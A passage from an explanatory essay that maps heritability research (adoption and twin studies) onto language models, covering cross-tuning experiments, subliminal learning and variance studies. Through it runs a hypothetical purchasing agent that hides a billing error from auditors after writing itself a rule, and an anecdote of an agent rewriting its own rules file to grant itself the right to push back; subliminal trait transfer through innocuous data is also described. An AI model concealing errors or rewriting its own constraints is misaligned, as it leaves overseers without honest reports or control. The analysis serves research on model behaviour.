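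Researchers also dispute how much adoption changes IQ. Locurto (1990), in *The Malleability of IQ as Judged From Adoption Studies*, disagreed with the common estimate that a change of environment could move IQ by 20 to 25 points, arguing that even studies of sharply contrasting homes supported a smaller figure. Willoughby (2021) concludes that the family has a small but nonzero effect compared with genes, and that this effect shrinks substantially after adolescence. The Swedish men had barely left adolescence when the army tested them, so their advantage may have faded later.

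### The French cross-fostering study

Researchers who study animals can separate origin from upbringing by *cross-fostering*, which means raising offspring of each origin in each kind of home. The French psychologists Christiane Capron and Michel Duyme came close to this with human children in a 1989 study. They searched adoption records for children whose birth parents had either very high or very low social status, and whose adoptive parents had either very high or very low status, and tested the children's IQ at about 14. The average scores were:

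| | High-status adoptive home | Low-status adoptive home |
|---|---|---|
| High-status birth parents | 119.6 (10 children) | 107.5 (8 children) |
| Low-status birth parents | 103.6 (10 children) | 92.4 (10 children) |

The rows show the effect of the home. Among children of high-status birth parents, those in high-status homes scored 12.1 points higher than those in low-status homes. Among children of low-status birth parents, the difference was 11.2 points. The average of the two, about 11.7 points, is the *main effect* of the home. A main effect is the average effect of one factor over all the levels of the other that the researchers sampled. The columns give the main effect of birth parents' status in the same way, with differences of 16.0 and 15.1 points that average about 15.6.

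The interaction is the difference between the two home effects, 12.1 minus 11.2, or 0.9 points. A high-status home seems to have helped both groups about equally. If children of low-status birth parents had instead scored 103.6 in either kind of home, a high-status home would have raised scores by 12.1 points for children of high-status birth parents and not at all for the others. The main effect of 6 points would then have been wrong for both groups.

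With 38 children, though, the study could not have detected most interactions. If IQs within each group had the usual standard deviation of 15, the margin of error would be about ±10 points for each main effect and ±19 for the interaction. So both main effects are probably real, but the data can't distinguish an interaction of zero from one as large as either main effect. An interaction takes much more data to estimate than a main effect because it is a difference between differences.

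Steve Sailer, commenting on an article at Beautiful Minds, notes that Capron and Duyme could find only eight children who were born to high-status parents and adopted into low-status homes. This group was the smallest because few such adoptions happen, but it was also the most informative. Without such adoptions, researchers can't tell whether high-status homes help children or merely receive children who would have done well anyway.

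Sailer also quotes a summary of the result as 58 percent nature and 42 percent nurture, close to the ratio of the two main effects. That ratio isn't a heritability. Capron and Duyme chose parents from the ends of the social scale. If they had replaced the poorest homes with middling ones, the effect of the home would probably have been smaller, while the effect of birth would have stayed about the same. The 15.6 points for birth also include any effects of the womb and of life before adoption.

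### Identical twins in separate homes

Identical twins who grow up apart seem to offer the most direct estimate of heritability, since their correlation should equal A. A contribution to The New York Review of Books gives the usual reading, that five studies with 158 pairs put the heritability of IQ at 0.75. Joseph (2022) recounts in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 "Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart" IQ Study* that researchers dropped the British psychologist Cyril Burt's work from this literature after suspicions of fraud emerged in the 1970s.

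In the remaining studies, many of the twins were not raised very far apart. *Twins reared apart do not exist*, by the mathematician David Bessis, re-examines the British study that James Shields described in 1958. Only twelve of its pairs grew up in unrelated families. Different branches of one family raised the rest, and in twenty cases one twin stayed with the mother. Most pairs were separated in their first year, but a few stayed together until they were seven, eight or nine. In the Minnesota study led by Bouchard, the average age at separation was five months.

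Joseph objects that the correlation between identical twins raised apart equals heritability only if researchers rule out everything else the twins share. He lists fifteen such factors, including the womb, similar looks, the culture they grew up in and the narrow range of adoptive homes. Bouchard replies that many of these would make twins differ, and that Joseph gives no evidence that the others affect IQ. Some of the fifteen are weak objections, because a condition that the whole population shares, such as the mass media, can't make twins more alike than strangers are. The womb is a stronger objection, though Bouchard cites work by Bronson Price suggesting that conditions before birth mostly make identical twins less alike, which would lead twin studies to underestimate genetic influence. But a mother's drinking or smoking can harm both twins, and neither side estimates the net effect.

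Bouchard has better evidence on whether similar homes made the separated twins alike. In the Minnesota data, similarities between the twins' homes had no substantial effect on how alike their IQs were. On 21 measures of family life, the twins' homes also varied more than those of a comparison group made up mostly of their spouses. Using Shields's study and the other older ones, the sociologist Howard Taylor had reported an IQ correlation of 0.75 for twins raised by relatives and 0.56 for twins raised in unrelated families. When Bouchard repeated the comparison with a second IQ test from the same studies, the order reversed, with 0.66 for twins raised by relatives and 0.77 for the others. In another reanalysis, the IQs of the 39 most thoroughly separated pairs correlated at 0.76, almost the same as for all 82 pairs.

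Bessis argues that the Minnesota team could have settled much of this with its own data. Fraternal twins who grow up apart also share a womb, a few early months and a reason for the separation. If those influences are equally strong for both kinds of twins, Falconer's formula cancels them out, just as it cancels out the effect of a shared home. The team had tested 30 fraternal pairs but left them out of its 1990 paper, citing limited space and the small sample. According to Bessis, Joseph later found the fraternal data and reported that the correlations for identical and fraternal twins did not differ significantly.

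That is weaker evidence than it appears. With 56 identical pairs and 30 fraternal pairs, a study would find no significant difference about six times in ten even if the true correlations were 0.70 and 0.45. Bouchard also cites a 1992 Swedish study of both kinds of twins, reared together and apart, which estimated heritability at 0.81 and found no effect of shared environment. Still, the Minnesota paper would have been more convincing if it had reported the fraternal correlation.

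### Sorting separated twins by their schooling

Horvath and Fabricant (2025) took a different approach, asking whether twins with more different environments end up more different. According to Petrova (2025), in *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling*, they collected every published case of separated identical twins that included both twins' IQs and some account of their education, which came to 87 pairs. They scored each pair on differences in curriculum, teaching and years of schooling, and then sorted the pairs into three groups:

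| Schooling | Pairs | Average IQ gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 52 | 5.8 points | 0.87 |
| Somewhat dissimilar | 25 | 12.1 points | 0.80 |
| Very dissimilar | 10 | 15.1 points | 0.56 |
| All pairs | 87 | 8.6 points | 0.80 |

Identical twins who grow up together typically differ by about 6 IQ points, and two strangers by about 17. Separated twins with similar schooling were therefore as alike as twins raised together, while the ten most differently educated pairs differed nearly as much as strangers. Genes can't explain why the gaps grew, since the twins in every pair are genetically matched. ScienceAlert's *Identical Twins Can Have Significant IQ Differences, Shock Study Reveals* suggested, based on this result, that IQ may depend less on genes and more on schooling.

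Ten pairs are too few for that conclusion, as both Petrova's article and Beautiful Minds' *Schooling impacts IQ* note. A correlation of 0.56 from ten pairs has a margin of error from about zero to 0.86, which includes the figure for the whole sample. The middle group's average gap and correlation are also inconsistent. With the usual spread of IQ scores, its correlation of 0.80 implies an average gap of about 7.6 points. Its gap of 12.1 points would require a standard deviation of about 24, so the group probably contained some very unusual scores.

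Schooling was not randomly assigned. A twin who was ill as a baby might score lower and leave school earlier, in which case the difference in schooling would partly result from the difference in ability. Twins with different schooling probably also had different incomes, diets and neighborhoods.

Bouchard's 2023 paper predates this study, but its main complaint applies. Researchers can divide a small set of twins into smaller groups in many ways, and some will produce a pattern by chance. Horvath and Fabricant devised both the scoring and the categories, so their result needs to be checked, either with a second IQ test on the same pairs, as Bouchard did for Taylor's work, or with new pairs. Petrova reports that Horvath and Fabricant called on other researchers to release individual twins' data, which would make such a check possible.

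Sailer describes a small but cleaner case from Colombia, drawing on work by the twin researcher Nancy Segal. A maternity ward mixed up two pairs of identical twins, so each family raised one of its own sons and one of the other family's. The two men raised in the city had 16 years of schooling, and the two raised in the village had 5. On Sailer's reading, the city men scored 22 and 7 points higher than their identical twins in the village. The mix-up was accidental, which rules out selective placement, but two pairs can't show how large the effect usually is, and schooling was only one of the differences between city and village.

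### Swapping the instruction data of two language models

Researchers can run cross-fostering experiments on language models deliberately, instead of relying on hospitals accidentally switching babies. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to find out where models' cognitive biases come from. Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgment, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself.

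Itzhak and colleagues used two base models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each model's developers had already fine-tuned a version of it on instructions paired with good responses. OLMo's instruction data was Tulu-2, which consists largely of conversations, and T5's was Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. The two fine-tuned models leaned in opposite directions on some biases, but the difference could have come from either the base models or the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each base model on each dataset separately, a procedure they call *cross-tuning*.

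To save money, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a limited set of added parameters instead of all the weights. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, making twelve models. The seeds set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added parameters.

They then measured 32 biases in each model, using 200 scenarios with five variations each for 30 of them. In an anchoring test, a model playing a manager chooses what share of the testing equipment to devote to a new protocol. In one version they ask only for the share, and in the other they first ask whether it will be more than 74 percent. The bias score is the difference between the answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

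When only the random seed changed, OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Averaging across seeds helped, but the averages for OLMo and T5, each fine-tuned on its own instruction data, still correlated only 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of the original finished models.

To compare whole patterns of scores, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a single point and tested whether the points clustered by base model or by instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which compares each model's average distance from its own group with its average distance from the other group. The score approaches 1 when groups are tight and well separated, and is near 0 when models are about as close to the other group as to their own. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028,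 and random grouping gave 0.014.

The pattern was similar in six models that other developers had fully fine-tuned, without LoRA, from Llama 2 and Mistral. Their instruction data was either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments.

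### Do the biases come mainly from pretraining?

The grouping is weak in absolute terms. Models with the same base were on average about 11 percent closer to each other than to models with the other base, while models with the same instruction data were about 4 percent closer. Noise from the seeds explains some of this weakness. The effect of the base model is probably real, because an algorithm that looked for two groups without any labels divided the models in almost the same way. But when Itzhak and colleagues compared models on individual scenarios instead of averages for each bias, the scores were 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, both statistically significant. Instruction data therefore had a considerable effect on that measure.

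An overall score can also hide biases that follow a different pattern. The average scores for three of the 32 biases show this:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias on valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Mental accounting | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Belief bias, or judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, depended on the base model and hardly at all on the instruction data. Loss aversion, or weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, depended on the instruction data and hardly at all on the base model. Mental accounting, or treating money differently according to arbitrary categories, seems to depend on the combination of the two, since Tulu-2 gave a lower score than Flan in OLMo but a higher one in T5. With three seeds per combination, some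 of the 32 biases would show such patterns by chance. The original OLMo model, which its developers fine-tuned on all of Tulu-2, scored −0.02 on loss aversion, so the loss aversion result may depend on the lower-compute training method. Still, "mainly from pretraining" describes an average over biases and may be wrong for any particular one.

There is also little basis for generalizing to other base models. Three seeds make the scores for OLMo and T5 more precise but don't add a third base model, just as testing two families repeatedly would not show how families in general differ. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, so the effect of "pretraining" could come from any of these. Llama 2 and Mistral are a closer match, with similar designs and the same size, which makes the replication valuable. However, six models can be split into two groups of three in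 only ten ways, so a perfect division by base model would arise by chance one time in ten.

The instruction datasets may have been too similar to make much difference. Both Flan and Tulu-2 teach a model to follow ordinary instructions, and Tulu-2's developers built it partly from Flan and ShareGPT examples, so the datasets overlap in both comparisons. Adoption studies have a similar problem when adoptive homes vary little, which makes upbringing look unimportant. A dataset written to encourage or suppress a particular bias might have had a much larger effect.

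Swapping datasets also can't detect an effect that both datasets produce. On valid arguments, the untuned base models showed almost no belief bias (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), while the original instruction-tuned models scored −0.32 and 0.50. Instruction tuning therefore brought the bias out, but the base model seems to have determined its direction, so it makes little sense to attribute the bias to only one of them.

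Cognitive biases are also different from values. A model's tendency to let a stray number influence a budget is weak evidence of whether it would hide a billing error from an auditor, and neither dataset was designed to change what a model treats as right. Stated values may be easier to move, since Geng and colleagues shifted GPT-5's positions through debate alone. All four base models also date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 11 billion parameters, and developers now train their models much more extensively after pretraining. For the purchasing agent, the experiment's design is more useful than its results, but an engineer would need to swap deployment histories, because pretraining and instruction tuning both happen before release.

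## What corresponds to genes, twins and homes in a language model

An engineer who wants to swap deployment histories between models, as Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data, first has to decide what counts as the model and what counts as its history. Behavioral genetics offers a set of counterparts:

| People | Language models |
|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights at release |
| Identical twins | Copies |
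| Home | Deployment history |
| Shared environment | A system prompt or product that a group of instances has in common |
| Nonshared environment (E) | Whatever differs between those instances, plus randomness in sampling |

A system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Whether it counts as shared environment depends on which copies of the model are compared. If two copies work for one company under one prompt and two others work elsewhere under another, the prompt is shared environment because it makes the copies within each company more alike. If every copy in the study has the same prompt, it can't explain any difference among them, however strongly it affects them all.

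*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposed a similar mapping, with the weights as DNA and the hardware, instructions and accumulated experience as layers of environment. Jeong describes an agent that could edit the file defining its personality and rules. The file changed 14 times in 30 days, and the agent made 12 of those changes. The agent deleted the phrase "eager to please" and gave itself the right to push back against instructions. The weights never changed, so comparing them before and after would not have detected these edits. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates why deployment history has to include what an agent writes for itself.

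Sampling randomness affects E in two ways. Because a model samples its answers, two copies with the same history can answer differently. Even with the randomness setting at zero, answers can vary because of how processors divide the work. During a test, this variation acts as measurement error, and more runs average it out. During deployment, its effects can become permanent. The purchasing agent may have written its rule about auditors because of one unlikely draw, and it then reread the rule in every session. More test runs would not remove the effect of that draw, just as measuring an identical twin more carefully would not remove the effect of a mutation that arose after the embryo split.

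### Why copies make fraternal twins unnecessary

Twin researchers need fraternal twins because identical twins usually share a home as well as genes. An engineer can instead give each copy of a model a separate history, drawn at random from the same pool.

Suppose each instance's score differs from the overall average by the sum of four independent parts: the model's average effect over all histories, the history's average effect over all models, the interaction between the two, and noise. Let their variances be 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 10.

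We can find the correlation between two copies of one model by multiplying their scores, as in the derivation of Falconer's formula. The model part is the same in both copies, so its product averages 4. The two histories are separate random draws, so the product of the history parts averages zero. The product of the noise parts also averages zero. So does the product of the interaction parts, because a model's unusual reaction to one history doesn't predict its reaction to another. The correlation is therefore 4/10, or 0.4, which is the share of variance due to the model's main effect.

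Two other pairings give the remaining shares. Copies that receive the same history differ only by noise, so they correlate at 0.9. Different models that receive the same history have only the history part in common, so they correlate at 0.3. Subtracting 0.4 and 0.3 from 0.9 leaves 0.2, the share due to interaction. This calculation needs no factor of one half and no equal environments assumption. It also captures effects that depend on combinations of weights, which resemble the dominance effects that twin researchers can't separate from shared environment.

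The calculation depends on assigning histories to copies at random. If a company gave one model all the negotiating and another all the bookkeeping, copies of each model would be alike partly because they did the same job, which is the same problem as selective placement in adoption studies. But an engineer, unlike a researcher studying humans, can start a thousand copies from the same release, assign their histories at random, and replay a recorded history to as many copies as necessary.

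Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, used this kind of repetition on a small scale. They had 11 models each play 100 invented people and put every persona through the same 11 life events, such as a promotion, a divorce or retirement. Each persona filled in a personality questionnaire before and after reflecting on an event. These histories were very short, since each consisted of a single described event.

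### Where the comparison breaks down

A child has a genotype before having any experiences, but almost everything useful in a model's weights comes from exposure to text. Training is an environment, so the line between what a model inherits and what it acquires is a convention. If we draw the line at release, fine-tuning just before release counts as part of the model's trained disposition, and the same fine-tuning just after release counts as deployment history. Itzhak and colleagues drew the line earlier, at the end of pretraining, and a study that did so would attribute less of the variation to "the model". Release is the more useful dividing line for the purchasing company's problem, because every customer starts from the released weights.

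Continual learning, in which a developer keeps training a model on data from its use, would make it even harder to separate the model's equivalent of genes from its environment. A person's DNA sequence stays almost the same for life, so a researcher can measure it at any age. Under continual learning, two copies of a model with different histories would soon have different weights. An engineer would have to save the released version and start each comparison from it.

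Models also lack anything like fraternal twins. In the model trees described in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), developers make every model except the original by fine-tuning the weights of exactly one parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg compare this to asexual reproduction in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They analyzed 1.86 million models on the public repository Hugging Face and found that merges, which combine two or more models, were much rarer than other ways of deriving a model.

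Merging two models would not produce a fraternal twin. The one half in Falconer's formula depends on each parent passing on a random selection of genes, but averaging the weights of the same two models in the same way always gives the same result. An engineer could compare a model with its fine-tuned relatives, but has no theory for predicting how alike they should be.

Family trees are a poor substitute for such a theory. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent are more alike than parent and child. If fine-tuning changed models at random, the siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent, because two sets of changes would separate them. But developers tend to make the same changes, such as dropping support for languages other than English. The study compared published descriptions of the models, including their licenses and intended tasks,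 rather than their behavior, so it isn't evidence about values. It suggests, though, that two related models may be alike because their developers wanted the same thing.

The shortage of independent base models is a more serious limit. Jeong points out that model families share training data, designs and ancestry through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Two models from rival companies are therefore like distant cousins. Even if they were independent, there would be too few of them. If an engineer measured five models perfectly and their effects followed a bell curve, the true variance among models of that sort could still plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. Adding copies of the same five models wouldn't narrow that range.

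### Subliminal learning and relatedness

For a while, subliminal learning seemed to give researchers a behavioral test of whether two models were related. Cloud and colleagues used the term for their finding that a model can pass on a trait through data with no apparent connection to it, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recount in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In a typical experiment, researchers give a "teacher" model a fondness for owls, usually by instructing it to love them, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student then picks owls much more often than before.

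In the original 2025 experiments, the effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same model, but not when developers had initialized them separately, setting each model's weights to its own random values before training. Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical reason: under certain conditions, if both models start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about.

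Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, proposed that the signal travels through accidental connections in the weights, not through any meaningful link between owls and particular numbers. They tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy version as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Meta's Llama, whereas noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaning. They concluded that teacher and student need the same initialization because otherwise they wouldn't share these accidental connections.

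Tang and colleagues tested that conclusion in October 2026 using models whose ancestry they could control. Most were versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Some versions shared starting weights, some shared the order of their training data, and some shared neither. The study also used OLMo models, which have a different architecture. The researchers fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the animal than any control was, and the median gain among those students.

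| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer occurred in every condition far more often than chance would produce, so it doesn't require a common starting point, though having one made a large difference. A test based on numbers alone would usually identify the same-model pairs, but it could not show that two models were unrelated.

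Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage with another training method, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each next word. Students acquired the preference whether or not they were related to the teacher. One reason may be that the signal is less hidden, since the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the calculation, some of the preference still passed between identical models, but almost none passed from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model. Transfer through the part of the signal unrelated to the trait may therefore still depend on shared ancestry.

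Transfer is also a poor measure of relatedness because it can be stronger in one direction than the other, while two sisters are equally related to each other. Pythia-160M's preference transferred to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but little transferred from any of them to Pythia-160M. These results may not hold for the values of a large commercial model. They come mostly from small models without instruction tuning, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colors. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often came after so much training that the students' language ability suffered.

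If they do hold, a deployment history that contains another model's writing could carry that model's traits with no visible sign. The known route is training, so this matters most when developers update a model's weights on text from deployment. Reading the text may not be enough to detect the traits. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues also tried and failed to identify the hidden trait by placing the data in a model's context.

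### How much of the variation comes from the model

Several studies have divided the variation in language models' output among its sources, much as twin researchers divide variation among people. For *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten versions of the request and ran each one 100 times per model. An automated system scored the ideas for originality, and the researchers also counted them.

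| | Model | Prompt | Interaction | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 41% | 36% | 12% | 11% |
| Number of ideas | 51% | 4% | 11% | 34% |

By the argument about copies, the model's 41 percent share of the variation in originality means that two answers from one model, each to a randomly drawn prompt, would correlate at about 0.41. The division was very different for the number of ideas, even with the same models, prompts and runs, so a model's share of the variation depends on what is measured.

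Prompts had little effect on the number of ideas partly because of which prompts were chosen. Most varied the wording or encouraged originality, and none was meant to change how many ideas a model gave. If one prompt had asked for three ideas and another for a hundred, prompts would surely have explained much more of the variation.

The "model" share also includes more than weights. Haase and colleagues used each provider's default settings, so differences in those settings count as differences between models. In the terms of the mapping, this confounds genotype with shared environment. The paper's margin of error for the 41 percent, 40.3 to 41.6, is misleadingly narrow for models in general because it comes from resampling the repeated answers of the same 12 models. Another 12 models might vary more or less, and allowing for that, the model's share could plausibly be anywhere from about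 26 to 67 percent.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for something closer to personality. They had 10 open models rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality, five times each, producing about 75 million ratings. On average, 32.1 percent of the variance was consensus, meaning the models agreed on which words to rate higher. Another 16.9 percent was what Kriegmair and Wulff call machine individuality, a model's tendency to rate particular words differently from the other models. The rest came from noise and from some models rating all words higher or lower than others did.

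The 16.9 percent is an interaction between model and word, not the heritability of model personality. The closest counterpart to the model's main effect is the tendency to rate everything high or low, which Kriegmair and Wulff set aside as response bias. That is reasonable, since a model that gives every word a high number may only be using the scale differently. But for an engineer whose agent has become more lenient about everything, that overall shift could be the finding that matters. Individuality also varied by scale, from 4.8 percent for pleasantness to 34.0 percent for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. Each model's deviations on one scale were better predicted by its own deviations on the other scales than by other models' deviations, so these deviations are unlikely to be noise.

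For questions about values, noise is a bigger obstacle. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as religion, abortion and respect for authority. They measured the standard deviation of each model's answers between repeated runs and between 30 versions of the system prompt, which differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. They then divided the sum of these two standard deviations by the standard deviation between models.

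In 49 of 117 cases (42 percent), noise and wording moved one model's answer more than the models typically differed from one another. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of national cultures, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

Adding the standard deviations for repeated runs and for wording makes the noise look somewhat worse than it is. If repeated runs vary by 0.3, wording by 0.4 and models by 0.6, the sum gives a ratio of noise to model differences of 1.17. If the two sources of noise are independent, their variances add instead, which gives a combined standard deviation of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.83. Averaging over many runs and wordings would reduce the noise further. But Nguyen and Ahmad used settings that produced no variation between runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that model's ratios are probably too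 low. The study is good evidence against trusting one answer to one wording, but weaker evidence that models' values can't be measured.

### What a single before-and-after test can miss

The purchasing agent's drop from 97 to 60 mentions in 100 runs is far too large to be sampling noise. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues repeated their personality questionnaire with no event in between, average scores on its five-point scales moved by 0.025 to 0.080, depending on the model. After an event and a reflection, they moved by 0.100 to 0.237. For GPT-5.5 the two figures were 0.064 and 0.100, so an engineer who skipped the retest would have attributed the whole change to the event, even though scores moved nearly two-thirds as much without one.

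Opposite changes can also cancel out. After a marriage, extraversion rose in 26 percent of personas and fell in 26 percent (medians across models). Comparing the averages before and after could have shown no change, even though about half the personas had changed.

A real change may also be the return of a trained disposition. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that when models play an assigned character through a long conversation, their measured personality drifts away from the character and toward that of the same model with no character assigned. If a company uses a system prompt to make an agent unusually candid, and the agent becomes less candid over six months, the prompt may have lost some of its effect even if the agent acquired nothing from its suppliers. *MicroVerse* (2026), which studies agents that edit their own identity profiles, raises the same concern, since a kind remark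 from a character written as ruthless may come from the underlying model and not from the character's experiences. To help recognize such a return, an engineer can test the model with no prompt and no memory and use the result as a baseline.

In Wang and colleagues' study, changes in personas' questionnaire scores hardly predicted changes in what the same personas chose in concrete scenarios (correlations between 0.003 and 0.105), so a questionnaire alone would be a poor guide to behavior.

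Finally, the engineer has tested only one agent with one history. The 100 runs all used the same memory file, so they measure that file's effect precisely but not how likely the agent was to write it. Suppose the engineer could replay the six months many times with fresh copies, and the agent wrote its rule about auditors in only a quarter of the replays. Copies with the rule would conceal the error in 40 runs out of 100 and the others in 3, an average of about 12 across all copies. The engineer's single test would then have overstated the job's average effect more than threefold. The same test on another copy would have found no change three times in four.

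## What a heritability figure does not tell you

An engineer can give copies of several models randomly drawn histories and calculate how much of the variation in concealment is associated with which model was used. This *disposition share* is the counterpart of heritability, and people can misread it in the same ways.

Many misreadings of heritability start with the word. In everyday English, a trait is heritable if parents pass it on. According to Moore and Shenk (2016), the technical meaning, a share of variation, comes from J. L. Lush's 1937 book *Animal Breeding Plans*. The philosopher Ned Block's *How heritability misleads about race* (1995) distinguishes heritability from genetic determination, which concerns what causes a trait. Genes determine that people have five toes on each foot, whereas the heritability of toe number concerns why a few people have more or fewer.

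### One person's share

Charles Murray, co-author of the 1994 book *The Bell Curve*, said in a CNN interview that a heritability of 60 percent means "60 percent of the IQ in any given person". Block objects that a single person's IQ has no heritability, because heritability describes differences between people. Murray later complained that the quotation lacked context and supplied more of what he had said, including that the balance of genes and environment varies a lot between individuals. The fuller quotation still treats heritability as a kind of average of the genetic share in each person's IQ.

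Suppose two people both score 100, the average. One has average genes and an average upbringing. The other's genes raised the score by 12 points and upbringing lowered it by 12. A heritability of 0.6 describes neither person. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, calls it absurd to divide a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his surroundings. Researchers who calculate heritability have replaced that question with one about how far people's heights depart from the average.

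A heritability of 0.6 does support a statement about averages. Among people who score 130, 30 points above the mean, genes account for an average of 18 of those points, if the influences add up and follow a bell curve. Identical twins of these people, raised in randomly chosen homes, would average about 118.

An engineer would repeat Murray's mistake by concluding from a disposition share of 0.4 that training caused 16 of the purchasing agent's 40 concealments. The 0.4 describes how a set of models differed over a set of histories. Working out how much training contributed to one agent's conduct would take a different kind of evidence.

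### Genetic conditions that a diet can treat

A highly heritable trait is not necessarily hard to change, though people often assume it is. Phenylketonuria is the standard example. Children with this inherited condition cannot properly break down phenylalanine, which is found in most dietary protein, and on an ordinary diet they develop an intellectual disability. A diet low in phenylalanine prevents it. When every child ate an ordinary diet, the difference between these children and others was genetic, yet a change of diet could remove most of it.

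Lewontin points out that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0 today and respond completely to a simple environmental change tomorrow. A heritability figure reflects only the environments people have already encountered, which don't include a new treatment. A low heritability doesn't mean a trait is easy to change, either. Many babies whose mothers took thalidomide during pregnancy were born with missing fingers. The cause was environmental, but no later change of environment could restore the fingers.

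A developer could likewise misread a high disposition share as proof that only retraining will help. Suppose the purchasing agent's concealment comes from a trained tendency that appears only when its notes contain complaints about candor. The company could keep such complaints out of the notes, which might stop the concealment without changing the weights. The developer would still have a reason to retrain the model, but the company wouldn't have to wait for that.

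### Corn seed and differences between groups

Lewontin gave the best-known example of the third misreading in 1970, and Block retells it. A grower takes two handfuls of genetically varied corn seed from one bag and grows one in a uniform solution with normal nutrients and the other in a uniform solution that lacks them. Every plant within a plot has the same conditions, so all the differences in height there are genetic and heritability is 100 percent. The plants in the second plot are stunted, and the difference in average height between the plots is entirely environmental. Block adds that the stunted corn could even have had a genetic advantage in height that the poor solution outweighed.

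Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, describe Lewontin's companion example, in which two populations differ genetically but neither has any genetic variation. Differences within each population are then entirely environmental, so heritability is zero, but the gap between the populations is entirely genetic. Heritability within groups therefore doesn't reveal the cause of a gap between them.

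Lewontin was answering the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen, who in 1969 had called it a reasonable hypothesis that genes were strongly implicated in the gap between the average IQs of Black and white Americans. *Philosophy of Science that Ignores Science* (Sesardic, 2000) defends Jensen's logic without taking a side on his conclusion. Sesardic accepts the seed example but says Jensen never inferred the cause of the gap from heritability alone. On this reading, high heritability within groups limits which environmental explanations of the gap are possible, and Jensen offered separate evidence against the proposed ones.

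If heritability is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 15 IQ points, nongenetic influences have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points (15 × √0.4). For those influences alone to produce a 15-point gap, one group's environment would have to be about 1.6 of these standard deviations worse than the other's. That is a large difference, but environments have changed by more. Block points to the Netherlands, where the average score of 18-year-old men rose by 21 points, or 2.2 of these standard deviations, between 1952 and 1982, far too quickly for genetic change to explain.

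The calculation also leaves out any condition that affects everyone in a group equally, such as the nutrient solution in the corn example or the way a society treats a minority. We therefore can't use heritability within groups to work out how much of a gap between them is genetic, or even which group has a genetic advantage, though Sesardic fairly objects to how critics described Jensen's argument.

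Suppose two companies use the same five language models for purchasing, and each company gives all five the same history. At the first company, the models conceal errors in 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent of runs. At the second, where managers complain about candor, they conceal errors in 32, 34, 36, 38 and 40 percent. Within each company, the disposition share is 100 percent. Yet the second company's higher rates come from its history, not from worse models, because both companies use the same ones. Pooling all ten agents would lower the disposition share to about 3 percent (a variance of 8 out of 233).

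### Family income and the heritability of IQ

Heritability in people also depends on whom researchers study. Block cites IQ heritability estimates of under 20 percent in infancy, about 30 percent in childhood, 50 percent in adolescence and 80 percent among older Swedish adults. One possible reason is that adults in industrial countries live in more similar surroundings than small children do, which leaves less nongenetic variation.

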